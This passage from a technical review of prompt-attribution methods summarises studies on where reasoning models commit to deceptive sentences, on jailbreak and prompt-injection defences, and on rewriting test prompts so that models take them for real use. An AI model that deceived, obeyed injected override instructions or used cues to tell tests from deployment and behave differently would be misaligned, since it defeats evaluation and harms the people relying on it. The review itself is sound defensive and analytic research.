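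Redundancy inside the model can also arise during the experiment. Heimersheim and Nanda describe components that become active only when another component fails. In one study, these backups compensated for about 70% of the lost effect, so the patch showed only the remaining 30%.

Patching detects only what differs between the two prompts. In another of their examples, one prompt asks which country Angela Merkel leads and the other asks the same about Joe Biden. Patching between them finds components that distinguish the two people, but not those that recognise a question about a political leader, because that information is the same in both runs. The contrasting prompt therefore has the same role as the reference in SHAP, and an analyst needs to report both prompts along with the patching result.

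#### Patching a deceptive sentence

*The Point of No Return* (Merrill and Srivastava, 2026) used activation patching on models that reason in text before they act. Merrill and Srivastava put four open models in five situations that reward deception, including Bluff, a card game in which players can lie about the cards they play. To find where a model commits to deceiving, they cut its reasoning off after a given sentence, sampled 50 continuations and measured the share that ended in deception. They treated a sentence as a commitment to deceive if it raised this share by more than 30 percentage points.

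For each such sentence, they took an honest sentence the model had produced from the same preceding text. They ran the model on both and copied activations from the honest run into the deceptive one across the whole sentence, but only at selected attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. The output score was the log-probability of the deceptive sentence. To select the heads, they ranked them with an approximation called attribution patching and took the smallest group of top-ranked heads for which patching at least halved the sentence's average probability per token on validation examples from Bluff. They used the same group in all later tests.

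The groups contained 0.8% to 8.3% of a model's heads. On new Bluff examples, patching them lowered the average probability per token by 45.5% to 75.4%, depending on the model. In the other four situations, which were not used to select the heads, the drop was 30.7% to 77.3%. Patching the same number of random heads typically lowered it by less than 15%, though by about 27% in GPT-OSS-20B. Activations from unrelated deceptive sentences also had a smaller effect than those from the honest sentence, which suggests that the content of the patch mattered as well as the disturbance it caused.

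These are large changes in the score. Halving the average probability per token makes a sentence of 14 tokens about 16,000 times less likely. But the score covers only one wording, and the model could still deceive using another. Merrill and Srivastava tested behaviour with a different intervention. They added the average difference between honest and deceptive activations at the selected heads while the model wrote its next 50 tokens. In R1-Distill Qwen-7B, this lowered the rate of deception from 63.0% to 51.9%. They call this a lower bound on what stronger steering could achieve, because the model could return to deception once the steering stopped. For anyone who wants to change what a model does, this result is still more useful than the drop in probability, though the effect is much smaller.

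### Attribution patching

Attribution patching estimates the results of activation patching from gradients. It has nothing to do with Shapley values and doesn't edit the prompt. If $a$ is an activation in the original run, $a'$ the activation that would replace it and $M$ the output score, *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) gives the true effect of the patch as

$$\Delta = M(a') - M(a)$$

and the estimate as

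$$\hat\Delta = \nabla_a M(a) \cdot (a' - a)$$

The estimate assumes that the score keeps changing at its current rate all the way from $a$ to $a'$. Attribution patching is faster than activation patching because it estimates the effects of all components with one run on each prompt and one backward pass to compute gradients, while activation patching takes a separate run for each component. A model can have hundreds or thousands of attention heads, so attribution patching is often the only practical way to search through them.

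The assumption fails when the score has levelled off. Suppose the score is the probability of a refusal, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, and a patch lowers $z$ from 6 to −6. The probability falls from 0.998 to 0.002. But the curve is nearly flat at $z = 6$, so the estimated fall is only 0.03, and the component looks unimportant. Attention weights can level off in the same way. *AtP* (2024) says the method misses some components for this reason, and corrects this by recalculating the attention weights exactly before using gradients for the rest.

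The estimates are poor in some models and adequate in others. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found that they explained only 27% of the variation in the true effects and, on average, made effects look about twice as large as they were. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared estimated and true effects in models that control robots. For one of them, π0.5, the correlation was 0.09, indistinguishable from zero. When directions in the instruction were changed, the estimated effect was strongly positive but the true effect was negative.

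Attribution patching's errors can be concentrated in a few components. In GPT-2, a model from 2019, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the total error, so measuring those four exactly would remove most of it. Merrill and Srivastava sensibly used attribution patching as a filter and then tested its selections with real patches, though the filter may still have missed heads that matter.

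### Making the edits the units

SHAP normally values a word by comparing its presence with its absence, but someone editing a prompt wants to know the effect of replacing one wording with another. The word values don't determine that effect. Mohammadi illustrates this with an invented score that depends on whether a piece of text is masked, kept in its original wording or replaced with an equivalent one. The word values are calculated without the equivalent wording, so using it could change the score by any amount without affecting those values.

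The solution is to use the edit game from the second section, whose units are possible changes to an intact prompt. Mohammadi wrote ten edits to the flight question that leave the choice between the flights the same. Edits that arguably changed the meaning, such as replacing "do you prefer" with "would you choose", were left out. The edits must also change different parts of the text, so that each combination produces exactly one prompt, whatever order they are applied in. If two edits change the same word, the analyst has to merge them into one unit or drop one.

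The table gives the results for Muse Glimmer in log-odds of choosing the cheaper flight. "Added first" is the effect of the edit on the original prompt, and "added last" is its effect when the other nine edits are already in place.

| Edit | Shapley value | Added first | Added last |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Flight" becomes "Option" | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Parentheses around "A or B" | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
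| Semicolon for the comma after each price | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| "costs" becomes "is priced at" | 0.09 | 0.38 | −0.12 |
| Two spaces after each option label | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Blank line after the question | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Space after the question mark | −0.01 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Both options on one line | −0.08 | 0.38 | −0.38 |
| "the following" becomes "these" | −0.09 | 0.00 | −0.25 |
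| "Answer with a single" becomes "Reply with one" | −0.15 | −0.25 | −0.12 |
| Sum of the ten edits | 0.50 | 2.00 | −0.37 |

Testing the edits one at a time would be misleading here. Their separate effects on the original prompt add up to a log-odds increase of 2.00, but applying all ten together raises the log-odds by only 0.50, the sum of their Shapley values. Putting both options on one line has a Shapley value of −0.08, but it raises the log-odds by 0.38 when it is the only edit and lowers them by 0.38 when it is applied last.

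For comparison, Mohammadi added an obviously meaningful change, raising the price of the cheaper flight from \$200 to \$350. This lowered the log-odds by 3.25 with the original wording and by 2.50 after all ten edits, so rewording the question weakened the effect of the price by almost a quarter. On this question, the price matters far more than any edit. But across all sixteen versions of the flight question, the ten edits together received more absolute credit than the price change in half the cases for Muse Glimmer and Qwen 3.8 27B. For the two Gemma models, the price change received more in three quarters of cases.

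An editor who has scored all 1,024 combinations of the ten edits can choose a prompt by looking up the best score, without using the Shapley values. Applying every edit with a positive Shapley value may miss the best combination, because each value averages over combinations that the editor won't use. The values are better for explaining which edits tend to matter. The best of 1,024 scores on one question is partly luck, so the winning combination needs to be tested on other questions.

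#### A word that works in one wording

The edit game can also show whether an effect survives rewording. In the original question, inserting "only" before the \$200 price made the cheaper flight Muse Glimmer's more likely answer. Mohammadi inserted "only" into all 1,024 wordings. It raised the cheaper flight's probability in 347 of them, lowered it in 429 and left it unchanged in 248, with an average effect on the log-odds of −0.01. When "is priced at" replaced "costs" in the otherwise original price line, "only" had no measurable effect.

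The measurement may have missed small effects in some of the 248 unchanged cases. The direct effects in the table are all multiples of 0.125, apart from rounding, which suggests that the scores come in steps of about that size. The main result doesn't depend on this, since "only" clearly pushed the answer in both directions. The word also lowered the probability of the cheaper flight in seven of the eight versions of the question with unequal prices, so the original example was the exception.

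Testing "only" on just the original question would have measured its effect there correctly but led to the wrong conclusion about the word in general. Held-out prompts should therefore include rewordings of the same request as well as different requests.

### Searching for a set of tokens directly

An analyst can search for tokens whose removal changes the output without computing Shapley values. Chang, Cao and colleagues (2025) introduced joint prompt attribution in *JoPA*. The method looks for the $k$ tokens that, masked together, make the model's original response least likely. In their example prompt, "Write a story about the doctor and his patient", masking either "doctor" or "patient" alone has little effect because each word suggests the other, so scores for single tokens can rank "his" above both.

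There are too many possible sets to try them all in a long prompt. The algorithm, which an earlier version of the paper, *XPROMPT* (2024), sets out in full, works as follows:

1. Calculate once, from gradients, how sensitive the probability of the response is to masking each token.
2. Mask the $k$ tokens with the highest sensitivity.
3. Pick one masked and one unmasked token at random, favouring those with high sensitivity, and swap them.
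4. Keep the swap if it makes the original response less likely, and otherwise undo it.
5. Repeat the last two steps a fixed number of times.

A joint search can distinguish cases that SHAP can't. The two games in the previous section have the same SHAP values, but the best pair to delete is different in each. A search over pairs finds it in both games.

The algorithm has weaknesses of its own. It computes gradients on the complete prompt, where redundant words often appear unimportant, so the search may start in the wrong place and depend on lucky swaps. The analyst also has to choose $k$ in advance. The search favours any set that makes the original response unlikely, even one that makes the prompt meaningless, so making a refusal less likely doesn't necessarily make an answer more likely. Chang and colleagues compared their method with random removal, integrated gradients and leaving out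 one token at a time, but not with Shapley values, so their tests don't show whether it finds better sets than Shapley values do.

Goethals and colleagues search for a set that meets a stated target. Their prompt-counterfactual explanation is a set of words or sentences whose masking brings some measure of the output below a threshold, when no smaller part of the set would do. The measure might be the share of answers that a classifier calls toxic. The search needs only the model's text:

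1. Generate several answers to the original prompt and continue only if the measure is above the threshold.
2. Mask each unit separately, generate new answers and record every unit that brings the measure below the threshold.
3. Combine the remaining units into sets and test them, smallest sets first and, among sets of equal size, those whose members had the strongest separate effects.
4. Skip any set that contains one already found, and stop at a time limit or after a given number of explanations.

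In one experiment, two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-1B, wrote news stories from headlines, and a classifier judged each story's political leaning. For a headline about Robert F. Kennedy Jr. challenging Donald Trump to a debate, 8 of Llama's 10 stories leaned right, and masking "RFK" reduced this to 3.

With only ten stories per prompt, some of these explanations will be due to chance. Suppose 60% of the stories from a headline lean right and masking a certain word has no effect. The number of right-leaning stories will still fall below the threshold of 5 out of 10 about 17% of the time. If a headline has ten such words, there is about an 84% chance that at least one will pass the test. Generating a new set of stories for each word that passes would remove most of these errors.

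Goethals and colleagues tested whether the words also predicted the leaning of stories from other headlines. They took the 20 words that appeared most disproportionately in the explanations and selected 100 new headlines that contained many of them. OLMo's stories from these headlines leaned right 49.8% of the time, compared with 38.3% for random headlines. Replacing the words with synonyms, such as "legal case" for "lawsuit", reduced the right-leaning share from 49.8% to 31.4%. The words therefore predict the leaning of new stories, and rewording changes it. But the test didn't replace other words in the same headlines for comparison, so it can't show how much the choice of words mattered.

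Their experiment with longer story prompts compared paraphrasing the sentences that the search had found with paraphrasing the same number of random sentences. The original prompts had an average negative-sentiment score of 0.39. Paraphrasing the found sentences lowered it to 0.28, and paraphrasing random ones lowered it to 0.31, so most of the reduction did not depend on knowing which sentences to change.

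#### When to search and when to use SHAP

Direct search is the better tool for choosing which tokens to remove from one particular prompt when the target is clear. It tests the actual removals, and for small sets it can also need fewer prompts. With 49 units, there are 19,649 ways to remove one, two or three of them, fewer than half of the roughly 48,000 prompts needed for 1,000 random orders, and the search can often end much earlier. In the headline experiment, the explanations contained just over one word on average, so leaving out one word at a time would have found most of them. The story prompts needed about two sentences each, so searching over combinations was worth the extra computation.

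Search is less suitable for describing how a prompt works. It returns sets of tokens that pass a test, but doesn't measure how much each token contributes or record words that have the opposite effect. A slightly different threshold can produce different sets. Because search selects for large changes, it is also more likely than an average over many prompts to pick out a case where masking has broken the text.

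The two approaches work well together when larger sets may be involved. The analyst can use Shapley values and left-out effects to narrow 49 units to ten candidates, including redundant words that tests of single words would miss. Testing all 1,024 ways of keeping or removing those ten, with the rest of the prompt intact, finds the smallest set of candidates that meets the target. The editor can then replace that set with natural wording.

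## What attribution-guided edits have achieved

Most published tests of attribution-guided edits evaluate them as a defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to fulfil requests it would normally refuse. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of these prompts that lead to a harmful answer. A model that answers nothing has an attack success rate of zero, so a useful defence must also let the model answer harmless prompts. Deleting almost any text can disrupt an attack, so attribution only helps if editing the chosen tokens works better than editing random ones.

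### Deleting the tokens of an attack

In *Explain-Delete-Defend*, Djema, Fouchal and Flauzac (2025) used SHAP to defend Vicuna-7B, an open chat model from 2023. They took harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test set, and added a suffix of apparent gibberish to each. An automated search had chosen the suffix to make the model start its reply by agreeing. They computed SHAP values for the tokens of the whole prompt, deleted the highest-ranked tokens all at once and generated a new answer. Another model, Llama 3.3, judged whether the answer fulfilled the request.

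Without the defence, every answer was harmful. Deleting the top 5% of tokens reduced the share of harmful answers to 20%, and deleting the top 20% reduced it to about 5%. Deleting anywhere from 15% to 45% kept the share between 5% and 13%, so the exact amount mattered little in that range.

Djema and colleagues also applied SHAP to a safety filter, a small classifier that labels prompts as safe or harmful before they reach the chat model. They deleted the tokens that contributed most to a "safe" verdict and ran the filter again. This worked less well, detecting up to about 75% of the attacks, but only after removing 55% of the tokens. When they deleted 25% or less of the tokens, detection fell below 40% for suffixes of eight tokens or more. Feature ablation, which scores tokens by removing them, detected about 30% at best.

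#### The cost of the defence

Djema and colleagues say that the filter version needs two forward passes, one before the deletion and one after. This count leaves out the passes needed to compute the SHAP values. The estimator they describe averages over sampled token orders, and a single order for a 40-token prompt takes 41 passes.

Djema and colleagues wanted a faster alternative to erase-and-check, a defence that runs the filter on many shortened versions of the prompt and rejects the prompt if any version looks harmful. When the attack is a suffix, erase-and-check only has to erase tokens from the end. For suffixes of up to 20 tokens, that takes 21 runs including the original prompt, about half as many as SHAP needs for one sampled order of tokens. According to figures they cite from the original erase-and-check study, checking a random 30% of the shortened versions, or about six, detects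 more than 90% of the attacks.

In this experiment, the SHAP version of the filter detects fewer attacks than erase-and-check and probably takes more compute. It could still be faster against attacks that scatter tokens through the prompt, because erase-and-check then has to try far more combinations. But Djema and colleagues tested only suffix attacks and give no running times.

#### An impossible ranking result

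Before testing the defence on Vicuna, Djema and colleagues checked whether SHAP could find the attack tokens. They used 100 prompts, each with a 20-token suffix, and report that the top 5% of tokens by SHAP value included all 20 suffix tokens on average. That requires a prompt of at least 400 tokens. But AdvBench requests are typically one sentence long, so a prompt with its suffix might have 40 tokens, and the top 5% would be two tokens.

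They also report that the share of suffix tokens found falls as they look further down the ranking. This can't happen either, because the top 10% includes everything in the top 5%. Perhaps they measured the share of the selected tokens that came from the suffix, which can start at 100% and then fall. That would be a weaker result, because a random selection would score 50% if the suffix makes up half of the prompt.

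#### No comparison with random deletion

Djema and colleagues didn't test random deletion, which might work almost as well as SHAP. In a 40-token prompt that includes a 20-token suffix, deleting two random tokens removes at least one suffix token 76% of the time, and deleting eight does so 99.8% of the time. The search had optimised the suffix as an exact sequence, so losing a few tokens might be enough to break it.

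They also didn't test harmless prompts. This is a serious gap for the filter version, because a filter that flagged every prompt with half its words missing would detect every attack. The fall to 5% also doesn't show that Vicuna went back to refusing sensibly, because the judge counted refusals, nonsense and empty replies all as harmless.

### Removing a single word

*Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2025) compares its edits with random ones. Its method, ConceptX, assigns values only to content words, such as nouns and verbs, and keeps words like "the" and "of" in every coalition. It deletes the words left out of a coalition or replaces them with neutral words or antonyms. It then scores the new answer by its similarity to a target, usually the original answer. ConceptX calculates each word's value from these scores as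 TokenSHAP does, so the values are Shapley-inspired but not strictly Shapley values.

Amara and colleagues tested the method on Mistral-7B-Instruct, a 2023 model, using 1,113 jailbreak prompts of fewer than 60 tokens. Each method picked one word or token, which the researchers deleted or replaced with an antonym, or with a random word if they found no antonym. A classifier judged the answers.

| How the word was chosen | Attack success after deletion | Attack success after replacement |
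|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.463 | 0.463 |
| At random | 0.383 | 0.348 |
| TokenSHAP | 0.312 | 0.343 |
| ConceptX, deleting absent words | 0.242 | 0.308 |
| ConceptX, neutral replacements | 0.281 | 0.309 |
| ConceptX, with "harmful" as the target | 0.315 | 0.317 |
| GPT-4o mini names the word | 0.233 | 0.278 |

With this many prompts, a difference of more than about 0.04 is unlikely to be chance. ConceptX therefore did better than TokenSHAP when the edit was deletion, and both did better than random deletion. But random deletion still lowered the attack success rate by 0.080, more than a third of ConceptX's reduction of 0.221. When the edit was replacement, TokenSHAP did no better than a random choice.

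The random baseline could also pick function words, which ConceptX never does. Part of ConceptX's advantage may come from always deleting a content word, regardless of which one. A comparison with deleting a random content word would have tested this.

GPT-4o mini did as well as ConceptX when asked to name the responsible word, and it needed only one call instead of many masked prompts. Self-Reminder, which adds an instruction to answer responsibly, lowered the attack success rate to 0.223 without choosing any word. The differences between these three results are small enough to be due to chance. Amara and colleagues argue that ConceptX is more transparent and reproducible than the alternatives. That supports using it for explanation, but someone who only wants fewer harmful answers would start with Self-Reminder. Amara and colleagues didn't test how any of these defences affects harmless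 prompts.

#### Sentiment and gender bias

Amara and colleagues also removed the word each method ranked highest from film reviews. On reviews that Gemma-3-4B had rated, removing TokenSHAP's choice changed the probability of the sentiment by 0.333 on average. The change was between 0.193 and 0.297 for the ConceptX variants and 0.132 for random removal. With Mistral, the best ConceptX variant had a slightly larger effect than TokenSHAP (0.253 versus 0.236). Amara and colleagues suggest that Gemma relies more on words such as "not", which ConceptX can't select. GPT-4o mini's choices had the largest effect for both models, at 0.417.

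A separate classifier evaluated the edited reviews, and neither Gemma nor Mistral rated them again. The experiment therefore shows that the methods found words that carry sentiment, but not that the edits changed the models' answers.

Amara and colleagues looked for the cause of gender bias but made no edits. They wrote 240 prompts by adding "You are a woman." or "You are a man." to neutral instructions. ConceptX ranked the gender word first or second in more than half the cases on all three models they tested, while TokenSHAP did so in fewer than 10%.

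However, ConceptX has an easier task because it ranks only content words. In a prompt with 25 tokens and eight content words, a random ranking of all the tokens puts the gender word in the top two 8% of the time, compared with 25% for a random ranking of the content words. ConceptX's result is well above 25%, so it probably does find the gender word. The experiment doesn't show whether removing that word would make the answers less stereotyped.

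### Editing instructions sentence by sentence

Tang, Pitis and McIlraith (2026), in *Optimizing a Margin of Safety via Prompt Repair for Large Language Models*, edit the operator's instructions and leave the user's request alone. They don't use SHAP. Instead, they compute the left-out effect of each existing sentence and the alone effect of each sentence they might add. Their output score is a safety margin, which compares a fixed answer that follows the policy, $y^+$, with a fixed answer that violates it, $y^-$:

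$$M(x) = \frac{\log p(y^+ \mid x)}{|y^+|} - \frac{\log p(y^- \mid x)}{|y^-|}$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer, so the margin compares averages per token. The procedure is simple:

1. Delete every sentence whose removal raises the margin by more than 0.2.
2. Add every candidate sentence that raises the margin of a minimal prompt, which only states the task, by more than 0.15.
3. Compute the margin of the edited prompt, and return to the original if the gain is less than 0.1.

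Tang and colleagues tried this on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model from 2024, in five cases:

- Privacy: the user asks for the last four digits of a client's social security number.
- Hazardous advice: the user asks how to neutralise a spill that smells of chlorine.
- Prompt injection: a request for a short biography of Ada Lovelace also tells the model to ignore its rules and download a secret key.
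- Evidence: the user wants last year's fourth-quarter inflation rate, using only verified government sources.
- Role confusion: the user claims to be a manager and authorises the model to reveal a client's PIN.

In the privacy case, a sentence that stressed urgency lowered the margin most, and a rule against disclosing personal information protected it most. Tang and colleagues deleted the urgent sentence, added a statement of the policy's intent and reinforced the protective rules. Together, these edits raised the margin by 14.41.

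The figure of 14.41 is hard to believe as an average per token. It would mean the odds in favour of the policy-following answer rose by a factor of about 1.8 million for each token. In an ordinary sentence, the first few words make many of the later ones predictable whatever the instructions say, so the average shouldn't change that much. The figure may instead be a sum over all the tokens of the answer, which would mean a much smaller change per token.

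#### A margin is not a violation rate

Tang and colleagues say their edits reduced violations, but they report only margins. To measure a violation rate, they would have to generate many answers before and after the edit and count how many disclose something they shouldn't.

The two measures can easily give different results. In the privacy case, the violating answer states that the digits are 4829. After the edit, the model might be less likely to produce that exact sentence but still make up different digits and phrase the answer differently. Or it might have refused every time before the edit, so a larger margin would have no violations to prevent.

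Tang and colleagues also tested five variations of the user's query in each case, and the average margin rose in all five cases. But they ran the procedure again for each variation, so they didn't test whether edits chosen for one query help with another. An operator needs edits that work across queries, because the same system prompt has to serve every user. The third step also discards any edit that doesn't raise the margin, so the reported gain can't be negative, and random edits that happened to raise the margin would be kept too.

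They acknowledge that the procedure doesn't account for usefulness. This matters in the evidence case, where the policy-following answer is that there isn't enough evidence, so a higher margin means the model is more inclined to decline an ordinary factual question.

#### Pruning instructions for an agent

*What Is a Skill Worth?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds usefulness into its attributions by using task performance as the output score. It studies skills, which are documents of rules, examples and scripts that tell an AI agent how to do a job. Its method, SkillSV, computes Shapley-style values but uses only orders of adding parts in which every partial document still makes sense. For example, it never includes an instruction to run a script without the script.

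The method values each unit twice, once with absent units deleted and once with them replaced by neutral filler of the same length. The difference between the two values estimates how much a unit harms performance just by making the prompt longer. If a unit's content is useful but its length does a lot of harm, the editor should shorten it rather than delete it. Li and colleagues report that pruning and compressing skills using these values had a negligible effect on performance across four benchmarks.

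These values take a lot of computation, because the agent has to attempt real tasks for every score. With 50 units, 40 tasks and only ten orders, the two calculations take 40,800 attempts. Li and colleagues avoid most of these attempts by using just eight tasks for each order and stopping once the partial document performs about as well as the complete one. By their formula, this reduces the total to about 1,900. But each unit still gets only ten measurements per calculation, so small differences between units remain uncertain.

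### Using gradients instead of SHAP

Gradients can identify influential tokens with much less computation than SHAP when the analyst has access to the model's internals. *Token Highlighter* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2025) uses them to defend against jailbreaks. It measures how sensitive the probability of the reply "Sure, I'd like to help you with this." is to each token's embedding, which takes one forward and one backward pass. It then scales down the embeddings of the quarter of the tokens with the largest gradients, and the model answers the modified prompt.

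Scaling the embeddings to 0.3 of their original size cut the attack success rate on Vicuna-7B from 0.730 to 0.142 across six kinds of jailbreak. Hu and colleagues found that scaling down random tokens was a weaker defence. It also had almost no effect on the quality of answers to harmless questions, so they suggest that quality depends more on how many tokens are scaled and how strongly than on which ones.

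The trade-off is clearest in their results for Vicuna with Self-Reminder also applied. The win rate is the share of harmless questions on which GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to an older model's.

| Embedding scale | Win rate on harmless questions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No scaling | 0.684 | 0.427 |
| 0.5 | 0.653 | 0.362 |
| 0.4 | 0.599 | 0.248 |
| 0.3 | 0.536 | 0.023 |
| 0.2 | 0.328 | 0.015 |

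Going from 0.3 to 0.2 prevents hardly any more attacks but makes the answers much worse. Someone who looked only at the attack success rate would choose 0.2. Hu and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which deleting tokens outright considerably reduced the quality of harmless answers. This makes it more worrying that *Explain-Delete-Defend* doesn't test for such a loss.

When the attackers were allowed to adapt to the defence, their success rate on Vicuna rose by at most 0.1, although later attackers may find better ways around it. The method isn't good at deciding whether a prompt is an attack, since it always highlights a quarter of the tokens. In harmless questions, it picked punctuation marks and words such as "How" and "Please". It also uses only the size of the gradient, so it doesn't distinguish tokens that encourage agreement from tokens that discourage it.

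#### Steering vectors from influential tokens

Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *GRAINS*, use attribution to change the model's activations and leave the prompt as it is. Their attribution method is integrated gradients, and the output score is the log-odds of a preferred answer against a worse one. They build a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers to add to the activations, in four steps:

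1. Find the three tokens in each example that favour the preferred answer most and the three that favour the worse answer most.
2. Mask each group separately and record how the activations at the last token change.
3. Find the main direction of change for each group over 50 examples, and subtract one direction from the other.
4. Add the result to the activations at every layer while the model answers new questions, then rescale them to their original size.

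The results include both comparisons that most of the other studies lack. The accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B (2024) rose from 34.15% to 47.37% on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers. The same procedure reached 38.47% with randomly chosen tokens, so about two thirds of the gain came from choosing the tokens by attribution. Accuracy barely changed on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, going from 69.27% to 69.15%, while another steering method, CAA, lowered it to 51.49%.

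The gain on Toxigen, a test of toxic language, is less certain. Nguyen and colleagues give the original model's accuracy as 51.19% in one table and 48.10% in another, so the improvement is either about 10 or about 13 points. On FaithEval, which tests whether answers stick to the given text, accuracy rose by only about 3 points.

Computing the vector took 96 seconds on one graphics card, and it can be reused for every new prompt. SHAP can take thousands of model runs for a single prompt and has to be repeated for each new one. But the vector doesn't show which word to change in a particular prompt.

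#### Cues that a prompt is a test

In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) looked for the tokens that lead models to treat a prompt as a test. If a model behaves differently in tests, the results are weak evidence of how it will behave in real use. Singh and Chaudhary applied integrated gradients to two Phi-3 models from 2024, using the log-odds of the label "Evaluation" against "Deployment" as the output score. They collected the phrases that pushed the models towards each label, and a language model used this list to rewrite test prompts to resemble real use.

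In tests on six small models and 200 prompts that the models tended to label as evaluations, attribution-guided rewriting changed the label to "Deployment" in 48.2% of cases on average. A steering vector built from other prompts without the attributions changed it in 27.0%. Using both changed it in 70.5%.

The attributions may have contributed little to this. Singh and Chaudhary also told the rewriting model to make the prompts sound like real messages and to remove the language of testing. A capable model could do that without a list of phrases, but they didn't try rewriting the prompts without one. They also measured only the label a model gives when asked, so it is unclear whether the edits changed how the models would behave in a test.

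### Comparing the evidence

The table leaves out SkillSV, which is meant to shorten instructions without changing the agent's behaviour. "Random choice" means applying the same edit to randomly chosen tokens.

| Study | Attribution | Main result | Random choice | Cost to normal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Djema and colleagues | SHAP | Harmful answers fell from 100% to about 5% | Not tested | Not tested |
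| Yuan and colleagues | SHAP | Harmless prompts answered rose from 91.6% to 98.7% | Not tested | Unsafe prompts answered rose from 68.5% to 70.0% |
| Amara and colleagues | Shapley-inspired | Attack success fell from 0.463 to 0.242 | 0.383 | Not tested |
| Tang and colleagues | Left-out and alone effects | Safety margin rose by 14.41 in one case | Not tested | Not tested |
| Hu and colleagues | Gradients | Attack success fell from 0.730 to 0.142 | Weaker defence | Lower win rate with stronger scaling |
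| Nguyen and colleagues | Integrated gradients | TruthfulQA accuracy rose from 34.15% to 47.37% | 38.47% | MMLU fell from 69.27% to 69.15% |
| Singh and Chaudhary | Integrated gradients | Rewriting changed 48.2% of labels | Not tested | Not tested |

In studies that compared the two, attribution-guided edits worked better than edits to randomly chosen text, but the random edits often achieved a good part of the improvement. They achieved about 33% of the gain in *GRAINS*, 36% for ConceptX and 53% for TokenSHAP. The share was about 73% in the earlier experiment by Goethals and colleagues, which paraphrased sentences to make stories less negative. The two studies that used SHAP itself did not test random edits, so the share is unknown for them.

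Of the two groups, only Yuan and colleagues measured a side effect. Their test is demanding because they made some of the unsafe prompts by changing harmless ones as little as possible. For example, a question about strangling a tangle of Christmas lights became one about strangling a person. An edit that simply made the model less cautious should show up on such pairs. The increase of 1.5 percentage points corresponds to at most about four of the benchmark's 240 unsafe prompts, which is too few to tell a real loss of safety from chance. Yuan and colleagues claim in their abstract that the edits maintain robust protections, but warn in their introduction that the edits may weaken them.

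Most of the models in these studies are small and date from 2023 or 2024, and token edits may have less effect on larger ones. In Singh and Chaudhary's experiment, the top 5% of tokens carried about 70% of the attribution in Phi-3 Mini but only about 45% in the larger Phi-3 Medium. Rewriting also changed fewer labels in the larger model, 48.0% compared with 59.5%. Two models from one family can't establish a trend, but changing a few words is less likely to change the output when influence is spread over more of the prompt.

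## Testing whether the attributions are faithful

An edit can improve a prompt even if the attribution behind it was wrong, because random edits often help too, so the attribution needs separate tests. An attribution is faithful if it matches what the model's output depends on, and plausible if it looks convincing to people. If a model refuses to answer "How do I kill a hung process?", a ranking with "kill" at the top looks right to almost anyone, whether or not that word caused the refusal.

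### Agreement with people

The easiest check is to compare the top-ranked words with words that people have marked as important. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, points out that such agreement measures plausibility and doesn't show that the model relied on those words. The 0.82 match in Yuan and colleagues' refusal experiment is also a measure of plausibility.

People also disagree with one another about which words matter. Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, asked four people to mark the relevant words in examples from eight datasets. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance), was 0.66 for one set of multiple-choice questions and between 0.29 and 0.41 for the other seven datasets, although the four people had only three examples per dataset in common.

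Sometimes a language model supplies the labels used to test attributions. In *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, Islam and Surdeanu (2026) had GPT-4o-mini mark the words that make a prompt safe or unsafe. They then trained a small classifier, LEG, to predict these words and whether the prompt was safe. On new prompts from the same dataset, LEG's words matched the labels with an F1 score of 80%, compared with 46% for SHAP's. Islam and Surdeanu conclude that methods like SHAP are less effective. But LEG had learned from GPT-4o-mini's labels and SHAP had not, so the comparison mainly shows which better reproduces those labels. SHAP was also explaining a different classifier. If that classifier reacts to words GPT-4o-mini didn't mark, a faithful explanation should disagree with the labels.

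Users' ratings also don't follow the technical measures of faithfulness. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) showed 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, explanations from eight variants of the Shapley value that differ in how they represent an absent input. The participants completed 3,735 reviews of cases such as loans and transactions. The variant with the best score on a deletion test, which replaces absent inputs with zero, was the one people were least likely to call clear. No variant made their decisions more accurate than having no explanation, but three clearly raised their confidence. The cases were tables of figures, so results may differ for prompts. Still, explanations that raise confidence without improving accuracy are a good reason to test faithfulness separately.

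### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and the deletion curve

*ERASER* introduced the two most common measures. Let $R_k$ be the $k$ highest-ranked units, $N$ all the units and $v$ the worth of a coalition, as before. Comprehensiveness is the score the prompt loses without the top-ranked units, and sufficiency is the score it loses when only those units remain:

$$\text{comp}_k = v(N) - v(N \setminus R_k) \qquad \text{suff}_k = v(N) - v(R_k)$$

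A faithful ranking should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Analysts usually average each measure over several sizes of $R_k$. Tropeano and colleagues, for example, use the top 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of tokens and take the model's confidence in its original answer as the score. For a single unit, comprehensiveness is the left-out effect, and sufficiency is the total minus the alone effect.

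A deletion curve continues the removal until nothing is left. The analyst removes the units from the highest-ranked to the lowest, records the score $s_k$ after each step and computes the area under the curve:

$$A = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{s_{k-1} + s_k}{2}$$

If the ranking is good, the score falls early and the area under the deletion curve is small. An insertion curve starts from the fully masked prompt and restores the units in the same order, so a good ranking gives a large area.

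Take an invented prompt with four words that can be masked, in which the score is the probability of a refusal.

| Words removed | Highest-ranked first | Lowest-ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Area under the curve | 0.29 | 0.71 |

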